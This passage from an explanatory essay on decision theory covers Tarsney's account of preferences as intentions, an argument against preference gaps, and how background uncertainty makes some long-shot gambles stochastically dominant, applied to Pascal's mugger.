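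Tarsney answers by treating preferences as a kind of intention. Intentions can be general. For example, a public official who decides never to take bribes already intends to refuse one that nobody has offered yet. On this account, Pascal strictly prefers one prospect to another if he intends never to choose the second in a final choice where both are available. Circular preferences then make no practical sense, because someone who preferred $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$ would intend to choose none of them if offered all three.

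Rationality then forbids agents from intending an act, or leaving it open, if every plan that includes it is stochastically dominated by some other available plan. Moving on and then taking 999 days is dominated by taking 1,000 days at the start. Pascal must therefore intend either to take the 1,000 days or, if he moves on, to refuse the 999. His choices fill the gaps in his preferences as he makes them. If he moves on intending to refuse the 999 days, he comes to prefer the long shot to them.

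Pascal could still change his mind and take the 999 days. Tarsney doesn't think rationality forbids this, but people without gaps can also lose out by changing their minds. The appeal to intentions is more convincing here than for the fanatic who wants to stick to a plan in the two-coin game. That fanatic has to act against a preference for swapping the prize, while Pascal's intention doesn't have to override any preference for the 999 days.

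A second rule is that the agent's intentions, taken together, must not form a partial plan that is dominated however it is completed. In the game with two coins, Pascal can't intend to swap every possible prize for a new ticket, because he would do better to keep them all. There must be some prize that he might keep, but he needn't decide in advance which one. He can even intend to maximise expected value in every choice until he meets a game of this kind, and leave open how far he would go then, whereas someone with a bounded utility function has already settled that.

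Tarsney admits that this view may permit too much and leave people with too little guidance. The view also conflicts with the common judgment that it is irrational to give up a long and happy life for a one in a googol chance of a better one. The rules about intentions determine what Pascal must do after turning down 1,000 days, but not whether he should turn them down.

### An argument against gaps

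Some philosophers think that a fully rational agent would have no gaps to fill. Harvey Lederman, Dean Spears and Christian Tarsney have given an argument for this that doesn't depend on sequences of choices. We can illustrate it with two people, Ana and Ben, and two careers, music and law. Suppose neither career is better for either of them, and the careers aren't equally good, since a small bonus for musicians wouldn't make music better than law. A coin toss decides what happens:

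| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| *First prospect:* Ana | music with a bonus | law |
| *First prospect:* Ben | law | music with a bonus |
| *Second prospect:* Ana | music | law |
| *Second prospect:* Ben | music | law |

Ana is equally likely to become a musician or a lawyer under both prospects, but only the first gives her a bonus if she becomes a musician. The first prospect is therefore better for her, and by the same reasoning it is better for Ben. It seems to follow that the first prospect is better overall.

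But whichever way the coin lands, the first prospect leaves one person in music with a bonus and the other in law. That isn't better than both being musicians, because we can't say the one in law is at least as well off as they would be in music. It also isn't better than both being lawyers, because music with a bonus isn't better than law. So the first prospect is better even though none of its possible outcomes is better than any outcome of the second. If we find that unacceptable, we must deny either that a prospect is better when it is better for everyone or that there was a gap between the careers.

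This is a strong argument against gaps between outcomes, but Constrained Permissivism doesn't depend on them. Pascal can agree that more happy days are always better and still have no settled view about which odds to accept for them. Any long shot that tempts him then offers a prize better than the sure thing, so if the long shot is the better prospect, at least one of its outcomes is better too.

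We could try to extend the argument by giving Ana and Ben lottery tickets instead of careers. We would then need a principle like Negative Reflection, from the Indus Valley argument, to rule out preferring a prospect that won't look better once we see how the coin lands. Someone with gaps has less reason to accept such a principle than the original one about outcomes.

### Value that nobody can affect

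The worry about too little guidance is less serious for someone who wants the world as a whole to go well. This person is uncertain about many things their choices can't change, such as how many people and animals have ever lived, how well their lives went and whether there is life in distant galaxies. *Exceeding Expectations* calls this background uncertainty and shows that it can make a risky option stochastically dominant when it wouldn't be on its own.

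The essay's first example is a choice between doing nothing and taking a gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. If we look only at the lives at stake, neither option dominates, because the gamble has a better chance of saving lives but also a greater chance of causing a death.

Now let $B$ be the unknown value of everything the choice can't affect, measured in happy lives, and consider the chance that the total reaches some level $x$. The gamble helps if $B$ is short of $x$ by no more than two lives and the gamble succeeds. It hurts if $B$ reaches $x$ with less than one life to spare and the gamble fails. Success and failure are equally likely, so the gamble dominates if, for every $x$,

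$$P(x-2 \le B < x) \;>\; P(x \le B < x+1)$$

The range on the left is twice as wide as the one on the right, so the condition holds if the curve describing our uncertainty about $B$ never changes in height by more than a factor of two over a distance of three lives. If our uncertainty spans billions of lives, the curve is likely to be much flatter than that.

Wilkinson's Indus Valley case depends on the same effect, but *Exceeding Expectations* also measures its strength. In one calculation, the agent is 95 per cent sure that $B$ lies within 500 lives of some central value, far more confidence than anyone should have about the whole universe. A gamble has a 50 per cent chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving some number of lives.

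| Lives saved if the gamble succeeds | Chance of success above which expected value favours it | Chance of success above which it dominates doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | about 25.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | about 0.30% |

For the gamble with two lives at stake, anyone who accepts stochastic dominance must choose nearly as an expected value maximiser would, even if their utility function has a ceiling or they have gaps in their preferences. With 2,000 lives at stake, the chance of success has to be about 12 times higher before the gamble dominates, so they have much more freedom to decline.

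Background uncertainty also weakens the complaint that expected utility theory is too strict about small bets. In the earlier example, a person is offered an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. Their uncertainty about the rest of their wealth might follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and tails that shrink exponentially. If the middle half of that distribution covers more than about $1,500, taking the bet stochastically dominates refusing it. In *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2024) prove that, under plausible levels of background risk, no theory can let people be averse to small risks, respect stochastic dominance and take their background risk into account. This includes rank-dependent utility theories such as Buchak's. Ines can therefore turn down the small bet only if she considers it in isolation or accepts a dominated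 option.

### When a long shot is small enough to refuse

Suppose the agent must choose between saving $s$ lives for certain and a chance $p$ of saving an astronomical number. As in the Indus Valley case, the long shot dominates only if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely as the sure thing to lift the total over that level. However large the prize, the long shot's chance of doing this can't be more than $p$. The sure thing's chance depends on how concentrated our uncertainty is, and it doesn't shrink as the prize grows. So if $p$ is too small, no prize can make the long shot dominant, and the agent isn't required to take it.

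A good measure of how widely our uncertainty is spread is the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the distribution. The lowest chance that can make the long shot dominant is then roughly

$$p \approx \frac{s}{\text{interquartile range of } B}$$

If the sure thing saves 10 lives and the interquartile range is a billion lives, the threshold is about one in 100 million. An agent who accepts stochastic dominance must generally prefer a one in a million chance of saving an astronomical number of lives to the sure thing, but can refuse a one in a trillion chance.

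*Exceeding Expectations* applies this to the mugger. An expected value maximiser who wants to refuse every offer needs a credence in the mugger's promise that falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows. An agent who accepts only stochastic dominance needs only a credence below the threshold, and is then permitted but not obliged to pay, however much the mugger promises.

The threshold also applies to Balfour's mugger, who wants a pint and whose story involves no magic. Tarsney uses an estimate that public health programmes can save a life for about $3,500. If the pint costs $7, the same money could save a five-hundredth of a life. With an interquartile range of a billion lives, the threshold is about two in a trillion ($2 \times 10^{-12}$). Pascal's descendant thinks buying the pint has a $10^{-17}$ chance of securing humanity's future. This is below the threshold, so he can refuse,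 although buying the pint has the higher expected value. But if he were more uncertain, with an interquartile range well above $2 \times 10^{14}$ lives, he would probably have to buy it.

It could easily be that large, since nobody knows an upper limit to the size of the universe, and we have little idea how many animals have lived or whether their lives were good. *Exceeding Expectations* accepts that dominance may require some gambles that look fanatical, and treats this as a discovery about those gambles instead of an objection to dominance. That is reasonable for someone who trusts stochastic dominance more than their intuitions about particular gambles. Barrett, who would rather give up stochastic dominance than let unaffected lives influence our choices, can draw the opposite conclusion.

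Tarsney applies the threshold to a donor who can spend $3,500 on saving one life or on reducing the risk of human extinction. On the book's estimates, the money has between a $1.4 \times 10^{-15}$ and a $3.5 \times 10^{-12}$ chance of preventing extinction and securing a vast future. After allowing for uncertainty about animals as well as people, Tarsney finds that these figures lie on both sides of the threshold, and suspects that a careful analysis would favour reducing the risk. Dominance is unlikely to require more tenuous precautions, such as avoiding restaurants for the rest of your life in case you are carrying an unknown pathogen that could end humanity.

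These results assume that the value of the world is the sum of the value of all the lives in it, with every life counting equally wherever and whenever it occurs. They also assume that what the agent can't affect is independent of what the agent does, and that the tails of the distribution don't thin out too quickly. A normal distribution fails this last condition however wide it is, because far enough out, the height of its curve changes by more than any fixed factor over a distance of three lives. *Exceeding Expectations* argues that the tails of our uncertainty don't thin out this quickly, because we have no evidence that would make us vastly more confident that the universe contains one enormous amount of value than that it contains one unit more.

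Dominance gives less guidance to people who don't care impartially about all lives, such as Bostrom's Pascal. If the interquartile range for the number of happy days Pascal has left is 10,000, dominance requires him to give up one day only when the probability of the reward is above around one in 10,000. His credence that the mugger will deliver is a trillion times smaller than that, so dominance doesn't require him to pay.
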